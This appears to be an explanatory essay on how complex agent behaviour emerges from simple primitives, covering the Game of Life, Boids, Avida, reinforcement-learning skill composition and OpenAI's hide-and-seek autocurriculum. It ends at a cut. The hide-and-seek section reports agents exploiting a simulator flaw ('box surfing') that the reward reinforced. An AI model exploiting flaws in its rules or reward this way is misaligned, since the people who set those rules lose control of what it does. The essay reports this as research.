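# How complex agent behaviour emerges from simple primitives, and when design constraints prevent it

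## What is a primitive, and what makes a behaviour emergent?

A system's behaviour is emergent when it arises from interactions among the system's parts, no single part contains it, and people can describe it without referring to the parts. A flock of starlings turns together although no bird directs the others. Ants leave chemical traces on the ground that help the colony find and share out food efficiently. An agent is any program, robot or animal that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Artificial agents, such as creatures that evolve in simulation, programs that learn from reward and groups of programs that run on language models, can also develop emergent behaviour that no designer specified. Designers still decide in advance which parts exist, which actions a system may take and which agents may communicate with each other. Each of these choices is a constraint,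 and constraints can prevent a useful behaviour or make it more likely.

The question of how wholes relate to their parts goes back at least to Aristotle, who distinguished some wholes from "a mere heap". The physicist Philip Anderson gave it its modern form in 1972 in "More is different", where he argued that nobody can extrapolate from a few particles to a large aggregate, and that each new level of complexity needs fundamental research of its own. Stepney, Polack and Turner, in *Engineering Emergence*, sort the later literature into three groups: philosophers who ask how mind comes from brain, biologists who ask how life comes from inanimate matter, and computer scientists who try to produce something like mind or life in a program. No single definition of emergence is generally accepted, and the same behaviour can count as emergent under one definition but not another.

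### Parts, rules and surroundings

A primitive is a part, action or rule that a system starts with and does not break down further. An interaction rule determines how the state of one part depends on the states of others. The environment of a part or agent is everything outside it that affects it, and often consists largely of other agents. Stepney and colleagues remark that in a simulated flock, each bird's environment is made up of all the other birds.

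Which parts of a system count as primitives depends on the level at which someone describes it. In computer memory, for example, the primitives can be logic gates, small circuits that turn input signals into an output signal. A single gate stores nothing, but several gates connected in a feedback loop hold a value after the input has gone, so the memory belongs to the gates and their connections together. An engineer who designs gates would instead treat transistors as the primitives, and a programmer would treat stored values as primitives.

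AI systems have similar levels. A language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers in the network, called weights, and a single weight is a natural primitive for a researcher who studies the network's internals. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop so that it can use tools, keep notes and act repeatedly. The scaffold is the ordinary program around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. An engineer writing a scaffold rarely thinks about weights. For the engineer, the primitive is a tool call, such as one request to search the web or run a file, even though producing it takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Someone assembling a team of agents may treat a whole agent as the primitive and consider only what it sends to the others.

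A claim that a behaviour is emergent is therefore incomplete without a description of the parts it emerges from. The philosopher Mark Bedau accepts this in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*. He says a property could emerge relative to one choice of lower level but not another, though he thinks the right levels are usually obvious.

### A moving object that no rule mentions

The standard small example is the Game of Life, which the Cambridge mathematician John Conway devised and Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, made famous. The game runs on an unlimited grid of square cells. Each cell is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. Time advances in ticks, and at every tick all cells change together according to three rules:

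- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A live cell with fewer than two live neighbours, or more than three, dies.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.

Conway experimented for a long time before he settled on these rules. He had three criteria, none of which required a travelling object: no starting pattern should have a simple proof that it grows without limit, some patterns should at least appear to grow without limit, and some simple patterns should change for a long time before they die out, freeze or fall into a cycle.

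Five live cells in the following arrangement make one anyway. Each block below shows the same sixteen cells of the grid.

```
start      tick 1     tick 2     tick 3     tick 4
. O . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . O .    O . O .    . . O .    . O . .    . . O .
O O O .    . O O .    O . O .    . . O O    . . . O
. . . .    . O . .    . O O .    . O O .    . O O O
```

Cell (r,c) is in row r from the top and column c from the left. At the start, the live cells are (1,2), (2,3), (3,1), (3,2) and (3,3). Cells (1,2) and (3,1) have one live neighbour each, so they die at the first tick, while the other three have two or three and survive. The dead cells (2,1) and (4,2) each have exactly three live neighbours, so they come alive. The dead cell in the middle, (2,2), has all five live cells as neighbours and stays dead.

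At the second tick, (2,1) dies with one neighbour and (3,2) dies with four, while (3,1) and (4,3) come alive. The shape is now a mirror image of the first one, shifted slightly. Geometers call this a glide reflection, which is how Conway's pattern, the glider, got its name. At the third tick, (2,3) and (3,1) die with one neighbour each, and (2,2) and (3,4) come alive. At the fourth, (2,2) dies with one neighbour, (3,3) dies with four, and (2,3) and (4,4) come alive. The result is the starting shape, moved one row down and one column right.

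The cells in the grid never move, and the rules refer only to a cell's own state and how many of its neighbours are alive. "Glider", "diagonal" and "speed" describe the pattern, and they are useful for stating facts at that level. For example, Conway proved that no pattern can travel diagonally faster than one cell every four ticks, which is the glider's speed. The glider isn't made of the same live cells throughout, either. Of the five original cells, only (2,3) is alive after four ticks, and it was dead one tick earlier. Runestone Academy's *Realism* compares gliders with hurricanes, which are patterns of air flow but still get personal names.

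Gliders can themselves serve as parts. Patterns called glider guns emit a new glider at regular intervals, and patterns called eaters destroy any glider that hits them. Bedau describes how streams of gliders act as signals, how guns and eaters combine into logic gates, and how Conway proved that enough gates make a general-purpose computer. At that level of description, the primitive is the glider rather than the individual cell.

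### Three rules for a flock

Agents that really do move give a less austere example. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate flocks of birds without scripting every flight path, and gave each simulated bird, or "boid", three rules in order of precedence:

1. Avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
2. Match the speed and heading of nearby flockmates.
3. Stay close to nearby flockmates.

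Boids that start near one another gather, line up and turn together. When the flock meets an obstacle, it can split and pass on both sides. No rule describes a split. It happens because each boid steers towards the centre of its near neighbours only, so it is unaffected if the far side of the flock turns the other way.

Reynolds first had boids steer by a single central point, which made a widely scattered flock collapse towards its middle all at once. He then made the centring rule local, so that each boid steered towards the centre of its nearby flockmates, and concluded that the motion people recognise as flocking depends on each boid having a limited view of the world. The way the rules combine also matters. Each rule produces an acceleration request, and when Reynolds averaged the requests, two opposite ways of dodging an obstacle could cancel out and leave the boid flying almost straight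 at it. So he allocated the available acceleration to the most urgent request first and gave the others what remained.

The rules of Boids are closer to the behaviour they produce than the rules of Life are. Boids have velocities from the outset, and a rule about staying close to flockmates already points towards a flock. Stepney and colleagues suggest grading emergence by how much the concepts a designer uses to write the parts differ from those an observer needs to describe the whole. By that measure, the glider is a stronger case of emergence than the flock.

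### When simulation is the only way to find out

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives the most influential definition of emergence for computer models. The definition applies to a system made of small parts, with a rule for how the parts change and a set of external conditions, which in a closed deterministic system are just the starting state. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the conditions, but only by simulation, because no formula can skip the intermediate steps. Simulating means applying the rule to all the parts repeatedly until the state appears or fails to appear.

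Bedau's example is the R pentomino, another pattern of five live cells. Conway followed it for 460 ticks and could not tell whether it would grow for ever. People learned by running the game that it settles down after 1,103 ticks. By contrast, in a variant that Bedau calls All Life, every cell is alive at the next tick whatever came before. Nothing in All Life is weakly emergent, because anyone can state its entire future in a sentence.

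Two other variants show that a system can be predictable in general and still weakly emergent in detail. If both birth and survival require exactly three live neighbours, every starting pattern quickly shrinks to a few frozen or blinking remnants. If both require exactly two, a disorderly "slime" spreads from almost any start. After watching a few runs, an observer can confidently forecast the type of outcome, but the only way to learn exactly which remnants or slime a given start will produce is to run it.

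Under this definition, whether a behaviour is weakly emergent depends on which derivations exist, not on human limitations. Bedau imagines a calculator of unlimited speed, which would still have to go through every step. If someone found a short cut, this would show that the behaviour had never been weakly emergent. The concept is therefore objective but awkward to apply, because it is hard to show that no short cut exists. Bedau says only that, as far as anyone knows, simulation is the sole method for deriving the behaviour of the R pentomino. He also grants that derivability comes in degrees, so there is no sharp line between weak emergence and ordinary consequence.

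On this definition, the path of a lone glider in empty space is not weakly emergent, because there is a short cut for predicting it. The glider moves one row down and one column to the right every four ticks, so its position ten million ticks ahead can be worked out with one division. For Bedau, whether a random scatter of live cells will produce a glider is weakly emergent. In two of his runs, one scatter had produced a glider by tick 26 and the other had produced none by tick 115, and he knows of no general way to tell such starts apart by inspection.

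Strong emergence is a much more demanding concept. In the version Bedau takes from the philosopher Timothy O'Connor, a strongly emergent property depends on the parts but also acts on them, with a causal power that no combination of the parts' powers accounts for. Bedau finds this "uncomfortably like magic" and, worse in his view, useless to science, since its defenders kept citing the same few papers, by then about twenty-five years old. By contrast, Stepney and colleagues quote the philosophers Campbell and Bickhard, who consider the downward influence of wholes on parts a fact, but they add that an engineer can leave the matter open. The dispute has little practical bearing on agents that run on computers, because each step of a run follows from the program, its inputs and any random numbers it draws.

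### Surprise depends on who is watching

In ordinary talk, people call a behaviour emergent when it surprises them. Ronald and Sipper (2001) turned this into a test. A designer describes the local interactions in one language, and an observer who knows the design describes the running system in another. The system passes if the observer still finds the link between the two surprising.

Surprise wears off, so Stepney and colleagues object that the test, taken literally, would make gliders emergent only the first time someone sees them, and not even then if that person had already heard of them. Ronald and Sipper anticipate part of this objection. They concede that people are easily surprised, and emphasise how much effort the observer needs to reconcile the two descriptions. But effort also varies with the observer. Most people can reconcile the two descriptions of a glider after ten minutes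 with pencil and paper, and doing so doesn't change the glider. Stepney and colleagues keep the two languages, drop the surprise, and ask only whether the second language needs concepts that the first one lacks.

Surprise is an even worse criterion for trained systems, since a developer may be surprised by what a language model can do only because they don't know what was in its training text.

### Emergence as a shorter description

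Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that any claim of emergence must at least show a shorter description of the system that still predicts its behaviour. Such a description comes from coarse-graining, which means replacing a detailed account of a system with a few summary variables. For example, molecular dynamics tracks the position and momentum of every particle in a fluid, while fluid dynamics predicts the flow from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. These summary variables "screen off" the particles, which means that once they are known, further facts about individual particles hardly improve the prediction.

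A glider's position, heading and phase in its four-tick cycle are enough to predict it for as long as it meets nothing, without a list of live cells. This shortcut disqualified the lone glider under Bedau's definition, but it is what Krakauer and colleagues look for. Bedau's account concerns how hard it is to get from the parts to the whole, while theirs concerns whether the whole has workable laws of its own. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, tries to join the two accounts by requiring both that simulation be the only route to a large-scale state and that the state be compressible.

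A short description is necessary but not sufficient, so Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, at least some of which typically hold where the term applies:

1. Scaling: with more parts of the same generic kind, a new internal organisation arises that allows a simpler description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as water does when it freezes, and the new organisation allows a new description.
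3. Compression: the system forms compressed representations inside itself and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
4. Novel bases: the system acquires an internal "alphabet" of elements with which it encodes regularities.
5. Generalisation: in a system that adapts, abilities that arise on one task help it with different ones.

Criticality is the only criterion that involves abrupt change, and emergence does not require it. Much writing on language models uses "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly as models grow, though researchers dispute how sudden the jumps are. Krakauer and colleagues do not count a jump in a test score as evidence of emergence unless there is a matching reorganisation inside the network. They are more interested in OthelloGPT, a small model that learned only from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello but formed an internal representation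 of the board. They are cautious even about this case, because a later analysis described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and they consider the evidence that the model relies on it weak.

### When evolution or training supplies the rules

Conway and Reynolds wrote their rules by hand, but most agents that people now build get their rules from some process of adaptation. Bedau's second example, a model by Norman Packard, is an early case. Its simulated agents search a flat world for resources. Their genes determine how they react to what is near them, and agents that gather enough resources reproduce, with random mutations. Bedau and a colleague added a gene for each agent's own mutation rate, but the program did not specify a good rate. When selection acted on the gene, rates fell and clustered between about one in a thousand and one in a hundred, and the population gathered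 resources more efficiently. In control runs without selection, the rates drifted without direction. When the experimenters scrambled every agent's behavioural genes at step 333,333, the rates rose, then fell again as the population recovered.

Reinforcement learning does something comparable within the lifetime of a single agent. The agent acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number the designer has set up to be high when things go well. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose its next action, so that it gets more reward over time. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network. The designer chooses the available actions, the reward and the training procedure, but does not write the policy.

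Krakauer and colleagues draw a distinction that helps decide whether a trained agent's behaviour is emergent or training simply put it there. In "knowledge-out" emergence, complex structure comes from simple interactions among simple elements. For example, quartz produces a voltage under pressure, a collective property of its silicon and oxygen atoms that nobody designed and no process selected. The Game of Life also fits this description well. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the system has drawn large amounts of structured information from a complex environment, through evolution or learning, and has adjusted its parts one by one. Examples include brains, economies and language models, as well as real flocks, because evolution shaped the birds' tendencies to keep apart, align and stay together.

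Knowledge-in systems can show emergence, but establishing it requires stronger evidence. If extensive training has in effect programmed a behaviour, Krakauer and colleagues would hardly call it emergent, and they hold that observing a system from outside cannot settle the question. A researcher has to identify both the large-scale property and the local mechanism that produces it. This is very difficult for a single large network, and they consider the evidence on language models incomplete in every respect.

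Teams of agents are easier to examine in one respect. If the whole agent is the primitive, the local interactions are messages and tool calls, which an experimenter can record and read. But language-model agents that divide up a job may still be repeating arrangements that people described many times in the training text. To show that the division of labour came from the interaction, an experimenter has to change who can communicate with whom, or what each agent sees, and find that the division changes too.

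## How are complex skills built from simple ones?

Complex skills are built mainly through composition, which joins existing parts into a larger whole, and selection, which keeps the wholes that are useful. Selection can only keep a combination that has already occurred, and a skill with many parts usually has far too many possible combinations for the right one to occur by chance. Whether a complex skill appears therefore depends heavily on whether the agent is rewarded for anything short of the full skill.

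### Programs that evolve logic

The clearest demonstration comes from *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003). The researchers used Avida, a software platform for digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves. Each organism's genome is a loop of instructions drawn from 26 types. The researchers wrote the ancestor by hand with 50 instructions, of which 15 handled copying and 35 did nothing. It couldn't perform any logic operations.

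In this Avida experiment, each copied instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing into a different one, and each copied genome had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. The world had room for 3,600 organisms, and each new one replaced either its parent or a neighbour. Organisms that copied themselves faster therefore left more descendants.

Copying speed depended on energy, because executing an instruction used one unit. Every organism received a basic allowance in proportion to the length of its genome. It could multiply its energy by reading in strings of 32 bits (ones and zeros), performing a logic function on them and outputting the result, which had to be correct in all 32 positions. The researchers rewarded nine functions. The simplest, such as NOT, doubled an organism's energy, while the hardest, EQU ("equals"), multiplied it by 32. EQU outputs 1 wherever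 two inputs match and 0 wherever they differ. The multipliers combined, so an organism that performed both NOT and EQU got 64 times the energy, but repeating a function added nothing.

Only one of the 26 instructions performs any logic. It is NAND, or "not and", which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. NAND is thus the only logic primitive, and organisms have to build every other function from it, with the help of instructions that move data around. An exhaustive search showed that EQU takes at least five NAND operations, more than any other function of one or two inputs. Here is one way to do it with inputs A and B:

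1. NAND A with itself, which gives "not A".
2. NAND B with itself, which gives "not B".
3. NAND the results of steps 1 and 2, which gives "A or B".
4. NAND A with B.
5. NAND the results of steps 3 and 4, which gives EQU.

Suppose that A is 1 and B is 0. Step 1 gives 0 and step 2 gives 1. Step 3 combines 0 with 1 and gives 1. Step 4 combines 1 with 0 and also gives 1. Step 5 combines 1 with 1 and gives 0, which is correct because the inputs differ. The other rows work out as well:

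| A | B | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 (EQU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

NOT, OR and NAND, which appear along this route, were among the nine rewarded functions, so an organism that could perform only some of the steps toward EQU could already reproduce faster because of them.

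### What happened when only the hardest function paid

Lenski and colleagues ran 50 populations with all nine functions rewarded, each for nearly 16,000 generations as measured by the ancestor's copying speed. EQU evolved in 23 of them. They then ran 50 populations in which only EQU was rewarded, and it evolved in none. The second group tried more genomes, on average about 21.5 million per population against 12.2 million in the first, because its genomes tended to be smaller and its populations reproduced faster. But there are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible genomes of length 50, so the extra attempts hardly helped.

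Fifty failures are statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 6% per population, so they don't prove that EQU can't evolve without rewarded intermediates. But even 6% is far below the 46% that the researchers saw when they rewarded the simpler functions too.

No particular intermediate was essential, though. In another 36 environments, the researchers withheld the reward for each of the eight simpler functions and each pair of them. EQU evolved at least once in every environment, and in 124 of the 360 populations (34%). The drop from 46% was not statistically significant. In the 23 original successes, the parent of the first organism to perform EQU could always perform at least four of the simpler functions, but for each of the eight, at least one of those parents couldn't perform it. The experiment doesn't show how many rewards a designer could remove before EQU stopped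 evolving, because the researchers only tried removing one, two or all eight.

The Panda's Thumb's *Once again, desperately dissing Avida*, a blog post defending the experiment against a critic, points out that the 23 successful lineages each performed EQU in a different way. None of them matched the program of 19 instructions that the researchers had written by hand. The researchers had specified EQU as a target and hoped it would appear, but nobody specified any of the programs that performed it.

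In one population, Lenski and colleagues followed every mutation from the ancestor to the final organisms. The first organism that performed EQU had 60 instructions. When the researchers replaced these one at a time with a blank, 35 proved essential for EQU, and 22 of those also supported simpler functions. A single mutation produced EQU, but only because nearly all the machinery was already present and used for other functions.

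The mutation just before the one that produced EQU had stopped the organism from performing NAND, a rewarded function, and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers undid that earlier mutation in the organism that performed EQU, EQU disappeared, showing that it depended on a mutation that was harmful when it arose. The same was true in 3 of the 23 successful populations, so a ban on harmful mutations would have blocked those routes to EQU.

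Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they rigged the result by choosing a function that organisms could build from simpler, rewarded ones. They replied that useful intermediates are exactly what evolutionary theory requires. The theory predicts that complex features evolve where such intermediates exist, and the populations with only EQU rewarded tested what happens where they don't. This is a good reply, but the experiment doesn't show how often useful intermediates exist elsewhere. Here the researchers supplied them, with a reward that doubled for every additional NAND a function needed. In other systems, competition between agents can supply them without anyone specifying them in advance.

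### Does training add skills or bring out old ones?

Language models trained with reinforcement learning run into a difficulty similar to that of the Avida populations that earned energy only for EQU. In the usual set-up, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the steps in the correct answers more likely. If every answer is wrong, they all get the same reward, and training has no success to reinforce.

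Unlike Avida's ancestor, language models have already learned a great deal before reinforcement learning begins. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new skills or only makes it use old ones more reliably. The standard measure for investigating this is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt therefore has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts.

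In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with few attempts at each problem, but the original models often caught up when given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the original models could already produce the lines of reasoning the trained models used. They also found that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed during training. On this view, reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable without giving it new abilities.

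Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, illustrate sharpening in a small case. They gave a model with 1.5 billion weights arithmetic problems in a number system with eleven elements and scrambled names. In some problems, the model had to apply a series of operations to a known number. In others, they gave it the result and it had to recover the starting number. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained versions of the model on worked solutions that went forward through the operations, on solutions that went backward, or on a mixture of the two.

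The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on longer problems. The version trained on both methods improved from 47% to about 96% accuracy, mostly because it learned which method suited which kind of problem. The forward-only version improved only from 57% to 58%. The backward-only version improved from 39% to 96% on problems that suited its method, but stayed at about 12% on the rest. Neither single-method version discovered the other method, although it would have helped a lot.

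### Learning to combine functions

The best-known evidence for the other side is an experiment by Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. To create a task that a model couldn't have seen in earlier training, they wrote 25 functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". They wanted to teach the model to apply one function to the output of another. For example, if one function removes repeated neighbouring letters and another appends the string's reverse, applying them in that order turns "aabc" into "abc" and then "abccba". The opposite order gives "abcba", so the model has to keep track of both the functions and their order.

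The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion weights, in two stages. In the first, they gave it each function's definition and had it write out solutions to problems with a single function. They kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions and trained the model on what remained, so that it had to memorise what each function's name meant. In the second stage, they withheld the definitions, divided the functions into two groups, trained the model on one group and tested it on combinations from the other.

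They compared several versions of the second stage. One used reinforcement learning on single functions, to check whether more practice with the parts was enough. Another used it on pairs of functions. A third used the same pairs but replaced reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model writes solutions and then learns to imitate the correct ones.

| Second stage of training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
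|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning, pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model trained on single functions reached about 90% accuracy on them but still couldn't combine them. The model trained on pairs with reinforcement learning could also solve some longer chains, with about 15% accuracy on four functions, although it had never trained on more than two. On problems with three functions, more than half of the other models' responses ignored the combination, for instance by analysing just one function. Reinforcement learning on pairs eliminated this error, and most of the remaining failures were mistakes in carrying out an individual function.

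Yuan and colleagues then tested whether the skill carried over to Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic Countdown skills solved 17% of three-number problems without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and training that included pairs of string functions raised it to 35%. A model with the same training on strings but without the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

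### How strong is the evidence for new skills?

Yuan and colleagues also measured pass@k, and found that the results depended on difficulty. On problems with one or two functions, the original model caught up with the trained one as attempts increased, as Yue and colleagues had reported. On harder problems, the gap widened with more attempts. With five functions, the trained model led by 4 percentage points on a single attempt and by about 25 points after 1,024 attempts. Yuan and colleagues take this as clear evidence of a new skill, and suggest that earlier studies missed it because they tested models on problems the models could already solve.

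The widening gap is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem from one in a million to one in a thousand. The gap would be about 0.1 percentage points on one attempt and about 63 after 1,000, and it would close only after millions of attempts. So a gap that is still growing at 1,024 attempts could come from sharpening a very rare success. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that any reasonable model would eventually succeed with unlimited attempts. No finite test can therefore establish that an ability was entirely absent before training.

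I find the transfer to Countdown more persuasive. If training had only made particular answers to string problems more likely, it is hard to see why it would help with arithmetic. A defender of the sharpening view could still reply that the model already had a general tendency to work through nested steps, perhaps learned from computer code, and that training strengthened it. The first stage may have suppressed this tendency, since it used only single-function problems. But in that case, rejection fine-tuning on pairs should have restored it, and it mostly didn't.

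The choice of functions is also flawed, because some of the 25 do the same thing under different names. For example, two repeat a string a given number of times. A function in the test group could therefore be a copy of one in the training group. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which reuses the task, cuts the list to 21 by dropping duplicates and functions that leave most inputs unchanged. The flaw probably made the original test somewhat easier than intended. It can't easily explain why the model that used rejection fine-tuning failed, since that model trained on the same pairs and faced the same test.

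### Knowing every part and still failing

Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe their result as "in tension" with that of Yuan and colleagues. They chained several of their arithmetic problems together so that the answer to one became an input to the next. When the model had seen worked examples of two-part chains, reinforcement learning greatly improved its performance on chains of three to five parts. When it had seen only individual problems, reinforcement learning on the same chains didn't help at all, even though the model could solve the parts.

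In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) offers an explanation for both results that distinguishes between whether a model can carry out each primitive and whether it ever produces a complete solution that earns a reward. To separate the two, Qu used two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, wrapping round after 9. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. The test problems used two to four operations, with at least one of each kind.

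Qu trained three small models on both operations until they performed each one almost perfectly. None of them solved any of 150 test problems, even with 64 attempts at each. Qu then applied the same reinforcement learning to all three, both with and without first training them on 100 worked examples of combined operations. The figures below are success rates on a single attempt.

| Model | No worked combinations: before | After | 100 worked combinations: before | After |
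|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 0% | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0% | 4.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 47.6% | 54.8% | 97.9% |

Gemma, a seeming exception, learned to combine the operations without any worked combinations, apparently because training could build on rare successes. Qu found in its training logs that, before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts.

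This explanation fits the earlier experiments well. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs of functions, which their model could already get right given enough attempts, so training had correct answers to reward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of at least three parts, so the model trained without worked combinations may have had no successes to learn from. Qu's evidence comes from tiny models on an artificial task, and Gemma's success was explained only after the fact. Still, I think this is the best available explanation of why such similar experiments disagree.

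It also casts doubt on the idea that a model must master every part separately before it can learn to combine them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues for this idea using questions about invented people, which required a model to combine memorised facts with facts in the text provided. Reinforcement learning generalised well to new kinds of combined question only if the model had first learned both skills. But after learning the two skills separately, the model could already answer between 24% and 35% of the combined questions, so reinforcement learning also had plenty of correct answers to reinforce.

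One case in Qu's experiment helps distinguish the two explanations. Some models learned the digit-moving operation by itself but saw the adding operation only in 300 worked examples that combined both operations. They almost always failed when asked to add alone. They also solved fewer than 1% of the combined problems at first, but reinforcement learning raised their success rate to between 17% and 40%. In this case, occasional success on the whole problem mattered more than mastery of each operation in isolation.

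### Practising the combination

Developers can train a model on separate skills or on tasks that combine them. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on separate mathematical skills, often reaching accuracies above 69% on each. In almost all cases, the models then failed on problems that required two of the skills together. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any reward for combining skills, which is consistent with their results from training their own model on single functions.

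He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared the two approaches directly. Their tasks involved data structures, the arrangements in which programs store information. One group of models practised single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another practised sequences of operations. The group that practised sequences also maintained or improved its performance on single operations, while the other group improved little on sequences. The difference was largest when a task split into branches whose results the model later had to merge. On larger problems of this kind, the performance of models that had practised single operations fell to almost zero, although they rarely failed at the operations themselves.

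Part of the explanation is that errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. He et al. add that the intermediate states in a long task can differ from those a model sees when practising one operation at a time. Practice on whole sequences exposes the model to the states that arise in long tasks and to the switches between operations.

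The structure of a combination also affects how quickly a model learns it. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tracked the expressions that models wrote while learning the arithmetic game Countdown. The models mastered shallow, balanced expressions before deep, lopsided ones. After training, they could also handle more numbers than they had practised with and some unfamiliar arrangements, but they remained unreliable on expressions with most of the nesting on the right.

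Most of these experiments use small models and artificial tasks, but some evidence comes from larger models and ordinary mathematics. In *Composition-RL*, Xu and colleagues (2026) joined existing problems so that a model needed the answer to one to solve the next. They trained models on joined pairs and tested them on chains of three. Accuracy was 69% for a model with 4 billion weights and 78% for one with 30 billion, compared with 40% and 58% after reinforcement learning on the original problems.

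He and colleagues also found preliminary signs of the same asymmetry in a pilot study on tool-use benchmarks. If the result holds up, a developer who trains an agent on each tool separately shouldn't expect it to chain the tools reliably. It would be better to include in training some short chains that the agent can already complete occasionally.

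## How does competition produce behaviour that nobody rewarded?

When agents compete, a designer can reward only winning and still get a long sequence of new skills, because each side's latest strategy changes what the other side has to learn. Opponents can thus supply the kind of intermediate tasks that the Avida researchers chose by hand. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) call a sequence of challenges that agents create for each other an autocurriculum.

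A thought experiment about Go shows what an opponent adds. In a one-player version, the player places black stones on a 19 × 19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player starts placing white stones, lining the edge no longer works. The best move now depends on what the opponent does, so an improvement by either player creates a new problem for the other.

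An agent that repeats whatever has earned it the most reward will earn less once its opponent adapts, and ordinary training then pushes it towards different behaviour. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation", and it doesn't require the agents to have any curiosity.

In self-play, agents train against copies or earlier versions of themselves, which keeps the opponent at about the right level of difficulty. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned this way. But the challenges may not keep getting harder. In rock-paper-scissors, the best choice against a population that mostly plays rock is paper. Once most of the population plays paper, the best choice is scissors, and then rock again. Richer games can also cycle like this if agents forget how to beat strategies that have died out, so successful self-play systems usually train against a varied set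 of older versions as well as the latest one.

### Six rounds of hide-and-seek

The best-known autocurriculum in a simulated physical world comes from OpenAI. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a play area with walls, rooms, two ramps and between three and nine movable boxes. Each agent could move, grab a nearby object or lock an object in place, and could combine these actions. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

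Each episode lasted 240 time steps. During the first 40%, the preparation phase, the seekers couldn't move and nobody received a reward. After that, the hiders received +1 while the whole team was out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The only other part of the reward was a penalty of 10 for straying too far outside the play area. Nothing in the reward referred to boxes, ramps or shelters.

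| Stage | What the agents learned to do | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | from the start |
| 2. Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them to form a shelter | about 25 million |
| 3. Ramp use | Seekers drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in | about 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them before they build | about 110 million |
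| 5. Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter | 380 million |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders lock all the unused boxes before they build | no count given |

Each strategy was useful only because of an earlier one. Moving a ramp didn't help seekers until hiders started building shelters, and locking ramps away didn't help hiders until seekers started using them. Baker and colleagues expected ramp defence to be the last stage, because it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool.

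The hiders also learned to divide the work, although the reward didn't assign jobs. They often brought separate boxes to the building site. In the preparation phase, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Smaller teams often ran out of time to lock everything, so the hiders' average reward kept falling even after they discovered surf defence.

Box surfing was a new strategy that exploited a flaw in the simulator. Agents could push themselves in any direction even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box could hold it and move it along, which a person can't do. The reward depended only on who could see whom, so training reinforced this trick in the same way as the sensible use of a ramp. This was harmless in a game, but the same process becomes a safety problem when the flawed rules are supposed to protect something.

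### How much the designers contributed

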